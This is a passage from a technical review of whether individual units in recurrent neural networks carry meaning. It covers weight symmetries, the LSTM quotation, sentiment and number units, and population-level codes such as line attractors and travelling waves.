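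Tanh qualifies because it is odd, its slope flattens out, and its power series, x − x³/3 + 2x⁵/15 − …, never ends. The function x + x³ doesn't qualify, because all its derivatives after the third are zero. The conditions on the weights fail only where certain polynomials in the weights equal zero, so randomly drawn weights satisfy the conditions with probability 1. If its outputs depend on both units, the weather network with tanh meets these conditions and therefore has exactly eight versions. The theorem doesn't cover the shift register with tanh, because the input reaches only unit 1, which leaves two rows of W at zero.

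A small example shows how a network's behaviour can determine its weights. Suppose a network with one input and two units outputs 3 tanh(2x) + tanh(x) after one step. Its kth derivative at x = 0 is the kth derivative of tanh there multiplied by 3·2^k + 1. If the network were linear, we could only get this multiplier for k = 1, where it is 7, and infinitely many pairs of units have input and output weights whose products add up to 7. With tanh, we also get the multipliers for k = 3, 5 and 7, which are 25, 97 and 385. Their successive ratios are 3.88 and 3.97, approaching 4, the square of the larger input weight. Dividing 385 by 2^7 gives 3.01, close to that unit's output weight of 3. After subtracting this unit's contribution, we can find the other unit in the same way. We can't determine the signs of a unit's weights, because −3 tanh(−2x) is the same function as 3 tanh(2x).

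Albertini and Sontag prove the corresponding fact for any number of units and inputs. This determines the reordering and sign changes that make W and C match between the two networks. They then examine how later outputs respond to a small change in the first input. σ is nearly flat at very large inputs, which isolates the effect of D. The remaining response passes through V, so V must act the same way in both networks on every direction the inputs can reach. Controllability means that the inputs can reach every direction, so the two V matrices also match.

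Albertini and Sontag's *Uniqueness of Weights for Recurrent Nets* gives a companion result for networks that start from any state. It keeps the condition on the rows of W, makes a slightly different assumption about σ, and replaces controllability with *observability*, which means that for any two different starting states, some input sequence leads to different outputs. Observability is necessary as well as sufficient. If two starting states always lead to the same outputs, the same weights give the same behaviour from either state, but no reordering or sign flip connects the two. Observability fails, for example, when some units have no path to the output, even through other units. Deleting those units gives a smaller network with the same behaviour.

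The excluded cases may matter in practice. *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2023) studies feedforward tanh networks with one hidden layer whose weights make some units redundant. For example, two units with identical incoming weights can divide their total output weight between them in any proportion. The sets of weights that compute the same function then form continuous paths instead of isolated points. Redundant networks are a vanishingly small fraction of all possible networks, but trained weights aren't random. Farrugia-Roberts suggests that training may favor redundant solutions because they are simpler.

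### ReLU, other functions and the LSTM

*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) applies the same kind of test to several other functions, allowing the matrix after σ to differ from the one before it. *Monomial Matrix Group Equivariant* (2024) gives the result for tanh.

| Function | Matrix changes to the state that the weights can absorb |
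|---|---|
| None (linear network) | Any invertible matrix |
| x³ | Reordering, and multiplying units by any nonzero numbers |
| ReLU | Reordering, and multiplying units by positive numbers |
| tanh | Reordering and sign flips |
| Logistic | Reordering |

When the nonlinearity is x³, the weights are far from uniquely determined, but no permitted change to them mixes two units. Singling out the axes therefore requires much weaker conditions than determining the weights.

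ReLU is neither odd nor smooth, so Albertini and Sontag's theorem says nothing about it, but the rescaling is easy to check. To double unit 1 in the two-unit ReLU network from the first section, double its incoming weights and its constant, halve the weight from unit 1 to unit 2, and leave its weight to itself alone:

```
V = | 0.5  -6  |     W = | 2 |     b = | 2 |
    | 0.5  0.5 |         | 1 |         | 0 |
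```

For inputs of 1 and then 0, the states are now (4, 1) and (0, 2.5) instead of (2, 1) and (0, 2.5). Rotating the state before ReLU and rotating it back afterwards, however, can change the result. ReLU alone leaves (1, 0) unchanged. If we first rotate the state clockwise by 45 degrees, we get (0.71, −0.71). ReLU then replaces the negative entry with zero, and rotating back gives (0.5, 0.5).

Rescaling doesn't change correlations, so it doesn't affect what a unit appears to track, but it can affect how the network handles noise. *Synaptic balancing* (Stock, Harvey and colleagues, 2021) shows that rescaled versions of a recurrent network give the same outputs in ideal conditions but respond differently to noise in their units. *Robot Fleet Learning via Policy Merging* proves that if none of the constants is zero, only one choice of scales minimizes the sum of the squared weights.

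ReLU networks can also have less obvious symmetries. Grillo and Montúfar (2026) prove in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* that if a feedforward network's input and hidden layers all have at least two units, some region of its weights has no symmetries except reordering and positive rescaling. They also construct a region where the network has further symmetries even though no smaller version could compute the same function.

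In an LSTM, the gates would single out the unit axes even without tanh. If the forget gate is 1 for the first entry of the memory cell and 0 for the second, the cell (1, 1) becomes (1, 0). On axes turned by 45 degrees, the same cell has coordinates (1.41, 0), and applying the same gate values to those coordinates would leave it unchanged.

Reordering the hidden units of an LSTM doesn't change what the network computes if the weights are reordered to match. *Learning Useful Representations of Recurrent Neural Network Weight Matrices* (2024) lists what must be reordered: the weight rows and biases for all three gates and the candidate, the columns of the four recurrent matrices, and the columns of the next layer's weights that take the state as input.

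Sign flips work too, but of the gates and the candidate, only the candidate changes sign. We can flip entry i by negating row i of V_z and W_z and entry i of b_z, then negating column i of V_f, V_i, V_o and V_z and the output weights that multiply entry i. The second set of negations cancels the flip wherever entry i is used. The gates therefore keep their values, both terms of c_t change sign, and h_t changes sign because tanh is odd. *Chirality Nets for Human Pose Regression* (2019) meets the same restriction in designing LSTMs whose state flips when the input is mirrored. The gates must stay unchanged, because a negated gate times a negated cell would give the original sign.

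Adjusting the weights of an LSTM can compensate for flipping the sign of a cell entry or reordering the entries, but not for rescaling an entry, because tanh(2c) is not 2 tanh(c). An LSTM with n cell entries therefore has at least 2^n·n! equivalent versions. Albertini and Sontag's theorem does not cover networks with gates, so it does not rule out others.

### Fixed axes without meaning

The nonlinearity thus stops the simple network's axes from being arbitrary, even though Balduzzi and Ghifary blamed it for obscuring what features mean. This answers the pessimistic argument from linear networks, where nothing favoured single units over combinations of units.

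The theorem implies that replacing units with blends of units would change what the network does, but it doesn't imply that units mean anything. A tanh network with random, untrained weights satisfies the theorem's conditions with probability 1, so its units are as firmly fixed as those of a trained network, yet nobody would expect one of them to track quotations. What each unit responds to depends on training, where the optimiser and any penalty on activity may also favour some axes.

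The theorem also does not imply that separately trained networks share the same units, since such networks rarely behave identically. Godfrey and colleagues tested this on image networks by joining the early layers of one to the later layers of another. With an arbitrary linear connection between the two halves, the joined network was nearly as accurate as the originals. When they allowed only reordering and positive rescaling of the units, it lost less than 10% in accuracy at all but one of the layers they tried. The two networks' units therefore corresponded considerably, but not completely.

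The same researchers repeated the rotation test that Bau and colleagues had used to count units matching labelled concepts. In ResNet-50, a standard image network, the share of interpretable units fell as the axes rotated. It did not fall in a version of ResNet-50 without ReLU at the points they measured, or in ConvNeXt, which has no ReLU there by design. This is direct evidence that an elementwise nonlinearity can make units more interpretable than other directions, but it comes from three feedforward networks, and recurrent ones might differ.

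### Inputs that a task never supplies

Albertini and Sontag's theorem requires two networks to agree on every input sequence, but a task includes only some of them. Suppose the weather network uses ReLU and the reports are never negative. All entries of V are positive, so no unit's total is ever negative and ReLU leaves every total unchanged. On these inputs the network is linear, and any invertible M without negative entries gives another ReLU network with the same predictions.

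The matrix M from the cart example is one of these. It changes V to

```
V = | 0.9  0   |
    | 0.4  0.1 |
```

The new unit 1 is the sum of the old units, so it represents "bad weather lately", and unit 2 is the same as before. After a report of rain, the new network's states are (1, 0) and then (0.9, 0.4), while the original's were (1, 0) and then (0.5, 0.4). To tell the networks apart, we need an input outside the task, such as −1 for rain and 2 for wind. The original state is then (0, 2), which sums to 2, but the new unit 1 is 1.

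Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, analyse the same effect in feedforward layers. Some designers make units unequal, for instance by fixing a few of each unit's weights at random values. The units may still be able to exchange roles if the inputs vary in only a few dimensions. A unit that gets no input from one pixel of an image, for example, may recover that pixel's brightness from neighbouring pixels. However, the exchange may require larger weights, and training that favours small weights could then prevent it.

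In *Task-Restricted Symmetries in Recurrent Weight Space*, Dräger (2026) notes that arbitrary rotations are not exact symmetries of trained tanh networks, and asks which other changes to V are harmless on a particular task. Dräger factors V as QTQ^T, where Q is orthogonal and T is zero below its diagonal except within some two-by-two diagonal blocks. The diagonal blocks describe how directions stretch and rotate, and the entries above them are one-way couplings between directions. Dräger put the directions with the largest eigenvalues in a leading group and the rest in a second group, then deleted couplings within or between the groups, leaving the input and output weights unchanged.

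In the copy task, a network reads eight symbols, each made of eight numbers that are 1 or −1, and then replays them without further input. One network with 72 units got every sign right over the first 128 replayed symbols, a score of 1.00, where guessing would score 0.5. The leading group had 64 directions and the second group had 8. Deleting the couplings within the leading group lowered the score to 0.876, and deleting those from the second group to the leading one lowered it to 0.639. Deleting the couplings within the second group left the score at 1.00, but there were at most 28 of them.

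Networks could copy without the couplings within the second group, but two of three other tasks depended heavily on them. Dräger trained three networks with 64 units on each of these tasks and measured error as a fraction of the variance in the correct answers, so always answering with the average would score 1. Deleting the couplings raised the error by 0.05 for remembering three switches, 0.94 for adding up inputs selected by context, and 2.08 for generating sine waves.

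Dräger points out that a deletion may be harmless because the network's activity never enters the affected directions. The experiments also cover only a few trained solutions in small tanh networks, and no LSTMs or GRUs. They delete couplings but don't rotate the units, so they don't show how much one could mix the units of a trained tanh network before it performed worse on its task.

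## Evidence from single units in language networks

Nonlinearities and gates make the unit axes special even before training, so evidence that a unit has come to mean something must come from trained networks. Between 2015 and 2019, three groups of researchers reported LSTM units that seem to track quotations, sentiment or grammatical number. Each network was trained only to predict the next character or word, without labels for the property its unit seems to track.

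### Quotations, brackets and line lengths

Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained character-level LSTMs on *War and Peace* and on the Linux kernel's source code. Their best networks had 723 memory cells for the novel and 620 for the code. They printed passages and coloured each character by the value of one cell. For some cells, the colours followed a recognizable pattern. One cell tracked the position in the line, another switched on inside quotation marks, and others followed the brackets and comment blocks of the code.

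Training passed error signals back through at most 100 characters, yet some cells tracked quotations and comments over much longer spans. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that these cells first learned from short examples and then generalised to long ones.

The networks also predicted better than a model that sees only the last 20 characters in places where such cells would help. On *War and Peace*, the LSTM was clearly better at predicting the end of a line, which comes about every 70 characters. On the Linux code, its advantage in predicting a closing brace grew with the distance from the opening brace, up to about 60 characters. These results show that the network keeps the information somewhere, but Karpathy and colleagues didn't ablate any cell, so they didn't show that the network reads it from the cells in the pictures.

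Later authors often cite this work for the share of cells that people can interpret. Krakovna and Doshi-Velez (2016), in *Increasing the Interpretability of Recurrent Neural Networks Using Hidden Markov Models*, credit it with a share of around 10%, but the cited work gives no share. In a May 2015 blog post, Karpathy estimated by eye that about 5% of cells were interpretable and that a large portion of the rest did nothing interpretable. He stated no rule for what counted as interpretable.

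The blog post also describes a unit in a network trained on Wikipedia's source text, where double square brackets mark a link. The unit switches on inside a link, but only after the second opening bracket. Karpathy guesses that a different unit counts the brackets. If so, the link unit depends on mixing, since it has to receive the count from that unit.

### The sentiment unit

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a 4,096-unit variant of the LSTM on 82 million Amazon product reviews to predict the text one byte at a time. In English, a byte is usually one character. They then ran the network over reviews that people had labelled positive or negative, recorded the values of its memory cells after the last character, and trained a linear classifier on those values.

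One unit stood out in the classifier's weights. Its final values over IMDB film reviews formed two separate humps, one for positive reviews and one for negative. A threshold on this unit alone classified 92.30% of the test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier with access to all 4,096 units.

Radford and colleagues also held the unit at 1 or at −1 while the network generated new reviews. Setting it to 1 produced lines such as "Best hammock ever!", and setting it to −1 produced "A waste of time and money." Some of the negative reviews contained positive sentences, perhaps because the training data had over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews. They gave only a handful of samples, and didn't count how often the tone changed or check whether anything else about the reviews changed with it, as Antverg and Belinkov would require.

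From the small gap between 92.30% and 92.88%, Radford and colleagues concluded that this one unit represents almost all the network's information about sentiment. Donnelly and Roegiest, in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested this by training classifiers with and without the unit. Their accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Reviews | All units | Sentiment unit only | All units except the sentiment unit |
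|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences from film reviews (Stanford Sentiment Treebank) | 91.76 | 88.52 | 91.87 |
| Short film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | 87.52 | 84.52 | 86.96 |
| Amazon customer reviews | 91.38 | 88.33 | 90.72 |
| Full-length film reviews (IMDB) | 92.28 | 91.46 | 91.77 |

A classifier using the other 4,095 units predicts sentiment nearly as well without the sentiment unit as with it, so those units must contain much of the same information. The original comparison couldn't have revealed this, because adding the other units to a classifier that already uses the sentiment unit would barely improve it whether they had a second copy of the information spread over them or contained none.

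Donnelly and Roegiest also drew 1,000 random sets of 100 units and found that most sets beat the sentiment unit on the Stanford sentences. This could happen even if the sentiment unit were highly selective and thousands of others were barely informative. Suppose each of 100 units, used alone, sorted reviews correctly only 55% of the time, and their noise was independent and normally distributed. The best weighted sum of all 100 would be right about 90% of the time, slightly more often than the sentiment unit alone. But Donnelly and Roegiest also report that some other single units rivalled the sentiment unit, which is evidence against its being unique.

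Neither experiment shows whether the network uses the unit. Donnelly and Roegiest deleted it from the classifier's inputs, not from the running network. While the network processed a review, the unit still fed into the gates and candidate values of all the other units, so its influence remained in the values the classifier received.

They also examined how long the sentiment information lasts. Adding the word "Wonderful" to the end of every Stanford sentence cut the full classifier's accuracy from 91.76% to 52.17%, and adding "Terrible" cut it to 72.16%. One extra word hardly affected accuracy on the much longer IMDB reviews, but ten brought it close to 50%. A classifier that used each unit's average over the whole text stayed at about 89% on the Stanford sentences with either word added. These tests used all the units, but they fit Radford and colleagues' description of the sentiment unit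 as an estimate of *local* sentiment. The unit probably tracks the tone of the latest text rather than the review's overall verdict.

The finding holds up in other networks. Donnelly and Roegiest trained their own copy of the model and again found one strongly predictive unit, as Nvidia had in an earlier reproduction. In both copies the unit had the opposite sign to the original, with high values for negative reviews. Separate training runs should disagree about the sign half the time, because flipping the sign of an LSTM unit doesn't change the network's output if the weights are adjusted to match. Donnelly and Roegiest nevertheless take the reversal as evidence that such units are artefacts of the network.

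### Grammatical number

Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, first tested whether a network makes verbs agree with their subjects, then looked for the units responsible. They used an existing LSTM, with two layers of 650 units each, that predicts the next word of Wikipedia text. In "the boy near the cars greets the guy", the verb must agree with "boy", although "cars" is closer. They counted the network as correct if it gave "greets" a higher probability than "greet" after "cars".

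They then fixed each of the 1,300 units at zero, one at a time, and repeated the test on sets of 600 sentences. Only two units, when zeroed, consistently reduced accuracy to around chance in the hard cases, where another noun differs in number from the subject. Unit 776 mattered only for plural subjects and unit 988 only for singular ones. The results below are percentages of correct verbs, and a dash means that accuracy fell by less than 10%.

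| Example | Intact network | Without plural unit 776 | Without singular unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the boy greets | 100 | – | – |
| the boy near the car greets | 99.2 | – | – |
| the boy near the cars greets | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| the boys near the car greet | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| the boys near the cars greet | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |
| the boy near the cars kindly greets | 91.2 | – | 54.0 |
| the boys near the car kindly greet | 99.2 | 63.7 | – |

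On real sentences, removing the plural unit lowered accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, while removing the singular unit had little effect. Lakretz and colleagues point out that plural verb forms are more common in English, so a network without number information would tend to guess plural. Most real sentences also have no noun of the opposite number between subject and verb, so a researcher testing only on real text could have missed the singular unit.

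They also recorded the gates of both units. The following trace of the singular unit uses invented numbers that follow the pattern they describe:

```
word read    forget gate    input gate    candidate    cell
boy              0             1            -0.9       -0.9
near             1             0.4          -0.9       -1.26
the              1             0             any       -1.26
cars             1             0             any       -1.26
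```

At "boy", the forget gate clears the cell, and the input gate lets in a negative value, which stands for a singular subject. The input gate is still partly open at the next word. Lakretz and colleagues speculate that this helps with compound nouns, where the second noun determines the number. After that, the forget gate stays near 1 and the input gate near 0, so "cars" has almost no effect on the cell.

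When the network predicts the verb, the output gate opens and the unit's output is tanh(−1.26), or −0.85. The unit has negative weights to singular verb forms and positive weights to plural ones. If these weights are −1 and 1, the unit adds 0.85 to the score for "greets" and subtracts 0.85 from the score for "greet". This multiplies the odds of "greets" over "greet" by about 5.5, and fixing the unit at zero removes the whole effect.

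The network also encodes number outside units 776 and 988. Removing any single unit did not hurt performance on easy sentences such as "the boy probably greets". Lakretz and colleagues trained a probe on all the units except these two, and it could decode the subject's number for several words. Its predictions reversed at the later noun "cars", because the other units had switched to the number of the latest noun. Units 776 and 988 kept the subject's number throughout. They almost always encoded the correct number even when the network chose the wrong verb, possibly because the other units outweighed them.

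### A syntax unit that works through mixing

The number units can keep their values only if their gates close at the right time. To find out what controls the gates, Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear model to predict, from the network's units, how deeply each word is nested in the grammatical structure of its sentence. The model explained 85% of the variation, and a small set of units had unusually large weights. One of them, unit 1150, rises at the subject, stays positive until the main verb and then drops sharply. It does this even when two other nouns and two other verbs come between the subject and the main verb.

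Unit 1150 is very strongly connected to the number units. Its weights to their forget gates are 8.1 and 11.2 standard deviations above the average incoming weight, and its weights to their input gates are 16.2 and 7.2 below. While it is positive, it therefore pushes the forget gates towards 1 and the input gates towards 0, which lets the number units keep their values. When it turns negative after the verb, it pushes the gates the other way, so the number units can store the number of a new subject.

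These weights are off-diagonal entries of V_f and V_i, so this is the kind of mixing that Balduzzi and Ghifary blame for making units uninterpretable. Here, though, the mixing helps keep the number units' meaning stable. Unit 1150 controls their gates, and without its signal they would be more likely to pick up the number of the wrong noun.

The evidence for unit 1150 is weaker than for the number units. Removing the whole set of syntax units reduced accuracy on hard sentences significantly more than removing random sets of the same size, except in one case where the difference was only marginally significant. But the search over single units identified only the number units, 776 and 988, and the other syntax units showed no easily interpretable pattern. Lakretz and colleagues chose unit 1150 partly because it looked orderly. However, they had found the number units by a separate method,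 and they had no reason to expect such extreme weights between those units and unit 1150 unless the units worked together.

They also report that their key findings recurred when they trained the same model from other random starting points and with other settings.

### Words that change almost every unit

Most units in these networks are very different from the ones described so far. In *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017), Ming, Cao and colleagues built a visual tool for studying whole hidden states. They found that each word generally changes almost every unit, and that a single unit may respond strongly to a set of words. They conclude that the network distributes most interpretable information over many units.

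This doesn't rule out meaningful units, because a unit can change at every word and still track one thing. A unit that tracks position in a line has to change at every character. A quotation unit could drift between 0.7 and 0.9 throughout a quotation and still mark it.

Ming and colleagues describe each unit by its *expected response* to each word, the average change in the unit when the network reads that word. This measure can miss units that depend on context. Suppose a quotation unit rises from −1 to 1 at an opening mark and falls back to −1 at a closing mark, and the text uses the same character for both. The changes of 2 and −2 occur equally often, so the unit's expected response to the quotation mark is zero.

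In *Response Characterization for Auditing Cell Dynamics in Long Short-term Memory Networks*, Hasani, Amini and colleagues (2018) removed the mixing between units by taking single cells out of trained LSTMs. They fed each cell simple test signals and measured how quickly it settled. In a 64-cell network that reads handwritten digits pixel by pixel, the cells that settled quickly in isolation also reacted sooner when the full network read a digit. Some of a unit's behavior therefore survives mixing, although its response speed doesn't tell us what it responds to.

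*Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019) also reports that most units have no clear interpretation, and warns that focusing on the few that do may be misleading. It studies the whole hidden state instead and finds that the network stores its running estimate of the text's sentiment as a position along a line in the space of hidden states.

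### The dispute over selective units

That warning rests on work by Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*. They asked whether units in image classifiers that respond mainly to one class of image matter more than other units. For each unit, they computed the selectivity ratio from the first section, with X as the class that produced the highest average response. They then ablated the unit and measured how much the network's error grew.

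A unit's selectivity hardly predicted how much damage removing it did. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095. In a network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Nearly all of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In a 50-layer network for the much larger ImageNet, removing selective units did no more damage than removing others.

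Morcos and colleagues also found that networks which had memorised random labels depended more on single units than networks which had learned real labels. Batch normalisation, which usually improves a network, made its units less selective. The researchers suggested that selectivity might even be harmful.

Other researchers replied in several ways:

- Zhou and colleagues objected to measuring damage over all classes at once, since their bed-detecting unit mattered a great deal for bedrooms and hardly at all overall. They also compared units with random directions. Removing a unit concentrated the damage on fewer classes than removing a random direction did, although the difference in overall accuracy was small.
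- Removing units one at a time can hide their importance if others duplicate them. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, one team confirmed the result for single units but found selectivity mildly beneficial when it removed many units together.
- The kind of selectivity matters. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, cite a 2018 study by Ukita in which image networks suffered more from losing units that were selective for the orientation of edges.

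Leavitt and Morcos argue that the results may conflict because studies rely on single-unit ablation. They penalized class selectivity during training instead of ablating units. In a follow-up study, they found that lower selectivity made networks more robust to natural-looking image corruption.

None of this contradicts the findings about number units. Morcos and colleagues asked whether selective units tend to be important, while Lakretz and colleagues searched for important units and then found that two of them were selective. Both results can be true of the same network if most of its selective units have little effect and a few have a large one. The choice of test also matters. Removing unit 776 has little effect on simple sentences, so the damage would probably be very hard to see in an average over all the words of Wikipedia. Morcos and colleagues also say that their results may not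 apply to units selective for features other than class, and they tested no recurrent networks.

### Finding units by chance

A researcher who searches thousands of units will find some that look meaningful by chance. Suppose a network has 4,096 units, all unrelated to sentiment, with independent and normally distributed values. If the researcher scores them on 20 labelled passages, the best unit will typically have a correlation of about 0.73 with the labels, ignoring its sign. That is slightly higher than the 0.71 for the invented quotation unit in the first section. The best correlation falls to about 0.36 with 100 passages and about 0.12 with 1,000.

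Character-level data makes it easier to mistake a coincidence for evidence that a cell tracks a feature of the text. A passage of 2,000 characters may contain only five quotations, which is closer to ten independent observations than to 2,000. Karpathy and colleagues found several cells whose forget gates were almost always above 0.9, so these cells kept most of their old value at each step. Two slowly changing quantities can easily rise and fall together by chance over a short passage.

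When people judge a unit by eye, they also try out different descriptions. If the unit doesn't match quotations, it may match capital letters, indentation or the last third of a sentence. The remedy is to choose the description first and then score the unit on new text, which the function-based method of Sellam, Lin and colleagues makes easy.

The main findings are unlikely to be due to chance. The sentiment unit classified 92.30% of the IMDB test reviews correctly, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.85 if the two kinds of review are equally common and equally easy to classify. For the number units, random variation in accuracy over 600 sentences is about one percentage point, while removing unit 776 lowered accuracy by 44 points in the hard plural case. There are no scores for the quotation cells. A cell that switches at the exact character where each quotation begins and ends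 would be hard to explain by luck, but the published pictures show only a few passages.

Chance aside, the published units are the best ones that people found, so they tell us little about a typical unit.

### What a rotation control would add

Bau and colleagues designed their rotation control to test whether the units of an image network are a decomposition that the network has learned, or whether a concept occupies some direction in the layer and the unit axes are no better than others. The 80% drop in matched concepts after rotation supports the first hypothesis. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) also reports that interpretability dropped significantly under rotation in both networks it tested.

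The same procedure would work for an LSTM. The researcher runs the network as usual, records its hidden state at every character, multiplies each recorded state by the same random orthogonal matrix, and scores how well each new coordinate tracks open quotations or sentiment. To ablate a rotated axis, the researcher subtracts the state's component along it at every step. The control also accounts for chance matches, since a search over 4,096 rotated axes has as many opportunities to find one as a search over 4,096 units.

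When Godfrey and colleagues removed ReLU from an image network, its units lost their advantage. An LSTM's tanh and gates might preserve that advantage, but the studies of quotation, sentiment and number units report no rotation control to test this. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues ran the control on language models, including three that were not transformers, but the version described in the first section compared the models with one another rather than with describable properties.

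Methods that use directions across many units can't show whether single units matter. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) tested newer recurrent language models by steering them, which means adding a vector to their internal values, and by probing them. It found that these methods mostly work as they do on transformers. But steering and ordinary linear probes would work equally well if the researcher described the state on rotated axes.

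On the four tests of meaning, the finds compare as follows:

| Find | Selectivity | Stability | Intervention | Rotation control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation, bracket and line-length cells | Clear by eye, no scores | Holds over 100 characters, no test on other kinds of text | Not tested | Not reported |
| Sentiment unit | Strong, but some other units rival it | Works on four sets of reviews, probably follows the latest text | Changes the tone of generated reviews, no counts | Not reported |
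| Number units | Strong | Holds across other nouns, several sentence types and other training runs | Strong and specific to singular or plural | Not reported |
| Syntax unit | Strong | Holds across several sentence structures | Tested only as part of a group, but has extreme weights to the number units | Not reported |

The number units would very probably pass a comparison with randomly rotated axes. If a single unit in a 650-unit layer carries all of a signal, a randomly rotated axis captures 1/650 of it on average, and even the closest of the 650 rotated axes typically captures less than 2%. Removing any one rotated axis would therefore leave the signal almost intact, whereas removing unit 776 or 988 brought accuracy close to chance.

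Radford and colleagues could train their sentiment classifier with a penalty on either the squares of its weights or their absolute values. The penalty on squares gives the same result however we rotate the axes. The penalty on absolute values favours solutions that use few units, so it helps only if the information lies close to the unit axes. It worked better when labelled reviews were scarce, which suggests that sentiment was concentrated in a few units. They speculate that the LSTM's elementwise gates encourage this alignment.

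## Meaning carried by groups of units

The number units and the sentiment unit were exceptions among hundreds or thousands of units that no one has found a meaning for. A hidden state can still hold readable information when its individual units have no clear meaning. Some trained networks store information along a fixed direction, and others along directions that change at every step. Some add together patterns that each span all the units, and others store several items along the same directions at different scales.

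### Adding up sentiment along a line

*Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, a 2019 study by Niru Maheswaranathan and colleagues, examined networks trained to label reviews as positive or negative. Its method begins with a search for *fixed points*, which are states that the update leaves unchanged when no input arrives. If F is the whole update and n is the number of units, the search minimises

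```
q = (1/n) ‖h − F(h, 0)‖²
```

which is zero at an exact fixed point. The researchers started from states that the network had visited while reading reviews, adjusted h to lower q, and kept the result if q fell below 10⁻⁸. They collected about 500 points for each network.

The points lay along a nearly straight curve, with positive reviews towards one end and negative reviews towards the other. Without input, the state settled close to a fixed point within a few steps and then barely moved. This arrangement, called a *line attractor*, can store a running total because the state can rest anywhere along the line.

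A linear network with two units can do the same thing:

```
V = | 0.5   1   |
    | 0.25  0.5 |
```

Every state in which unit 1 is twice unit 2 is a fixed point. For example, V turns (2, 1) into (2, 1). Suppose "delicious" adds (1, 0) to the state and "mediocre" adds (0, −1). After "delicious" and one neutral word, the state is (0.5, 0.25), and further neutral words don't change it. If "mediocre" comes next, the state becomes (0.5, −0.75), then settles at (−0.5, −0.25) one step later. "Mediocre" therefore counts twice as much as "delicious". A word that adds (2, −1) has no effect on the state after one step. A word's lasting effect depends on what it adds to unit 1 plus twice what it adds to unit 2, but the network stores that effect along a different direction, the line of fixed points.

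Real networks are nonlinear, so Maheswaranathan and colleagues *linearised* them. Close to a fixed point h*, small changes have nearly proportional effects:

```
h_t − h* ≈ J (h_{t-1} − h*) + K x_t
```

J measures how much each unit's next value changes when each unit's current value changes slightly, and K does the same for the inputs. J has the same role as V in a linear network, so a word read k steps ago contributes J^k K x. Along an eigenvector of J whose eigenvalue λ satisfies |λ| < 1, the size of this contribution is multiplied by |λ| at every step and falls to 37% of its original value after 1/|ln|λ|| steps.

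In an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, a word's effect on the hidden state took about 1,000 words to decay to 37% of its original size along the slowest direction, about 100 words along the next two, and less along all the others. Over an average review of about 175 words, the slowest direction keeps 84% of a word's effect, while the next two keep about 17%. The slowest direction ran along a line of fixed points, and the output weights pointed the same way. Positive and negative words pushed the state in opposite directions and neutral words hardly moved it, so the network was mostly counting positive and negative words.

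The researchers found similar lines in four kinds of recurrent network and three collections of reviews, although a simple recurrent network trained on Yelp also had an unstable oscillation. Two or three principal components accounted for about 90% of the variation in the Yelp LSTM's states. As in Elman's network, individual units carried mixed information, but the main direction had a consistent meaning.

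Counting words can't be the whole explanation, because it would treat "not bad" as two separate words. On Yelp, the LSTM classified 95.05% of reviews correctly, compared with 93.37% for a classifier that ignores word order, so the LSTM probably used something else as well. Maheswaranathan and colleagues did not identify what it was. Their linear model predicted the next state with an error of about 10%, but these errors accumulated over a review, so it classified reviews much less accurately than the LSTM.

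The line is the same whichever axes we use to describe the state, so it could run along a single sentiment unit or across hundreds of units.

### Items that pass from slot to slot

A network that repeats a list has to keep several items separate and produce them in order. Karuvally, Sejnowski and Siegelmann (2024), in *Hidden Traveling Waves bind Working Memory Variables in Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained simple tanh networks on this task. The network receives eight items, each made of eight numbers that are 1 or −1, and then repeats the list over and over without further input.

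They proposed that the network works like a shift register whose end feeds back into its beginning. Each item occupies one slot. At every step, each item moves down one slot, and the item in slot 1 returns to the top slot, where the output weights read it. With three items it would look like this:

```
                slot 1    slot 2    slot 3 (read out)
list stored       A         B         C
next step         B         C         A
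next step         C         A         B
next step         A         B         C
```

Karuvally and colleagues call this a travelling wave because a pattern of activity moves along the slots without changing. The slots are groups of directions, not units. When the researchers plotted the units of a trained network, they saw no pattern connected to the list.

Karuvally, Delmastro and Siegelmann (2023), in *Episodic Memory Theory for the Mechanistic Interpretation of Recurrent Neural Networks*, had already explained how to find the slots from the trained weights. The output weights give the directions of slot 8. Slot 8's contents move to slot 7 at the next step, so multiplying slot 8's directions by V gives slot 7's directions. Multiplying again gives slot 6's, and so on. The method also removes components that fade quickly, since they can't hold a lasting memory. With the slot directions as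 axes, the same hidden states show the items moving from slot 8 to slot 1. The recurrent weights also become readable, with each slot copying its contents to the next.

The eigenvalues of V provide a check that doesn't depend on the axes. If every item returns to its starting place after eight steps, the eigenvalues that maintain the list must have angles in the complex plane that are multiples of 45 degrees. In networks with 128 units that repeated the list perfectly, the angles differed from these predictions by an average of 0.03 degrees. On three other tasks, where the item entering slot 8 was a combination of the stored ones, the average error was below one degree whenever the comparison was possible. The comparison covered 20 training runs per setting but ignored the sizes of the eigenvalues.

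A list of eight items, each made of eight numbers, needs 64 dimensions. Dräger's copying network, trained on the same kind of task, had a leading group of exactly 64 directions. Karuvally and colleagues gave their network only 64 units and no weight penalty, and it reached 97% accuracy. But V had a lower rank than the theory predicts, so they couldn't make the comparison. They think such a network compresses the list.

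According to the 2023 paper, the new axes sometimes reveal no pattern even when the eigenvalues match, because small errors in the estimated directions can hide it. The method also treats the network as linear, which seems to work on these tasks. When a network is nearly linear, tanh hardly distinguishes the unit axes from other directions, which may be why the slots don't line up with units.

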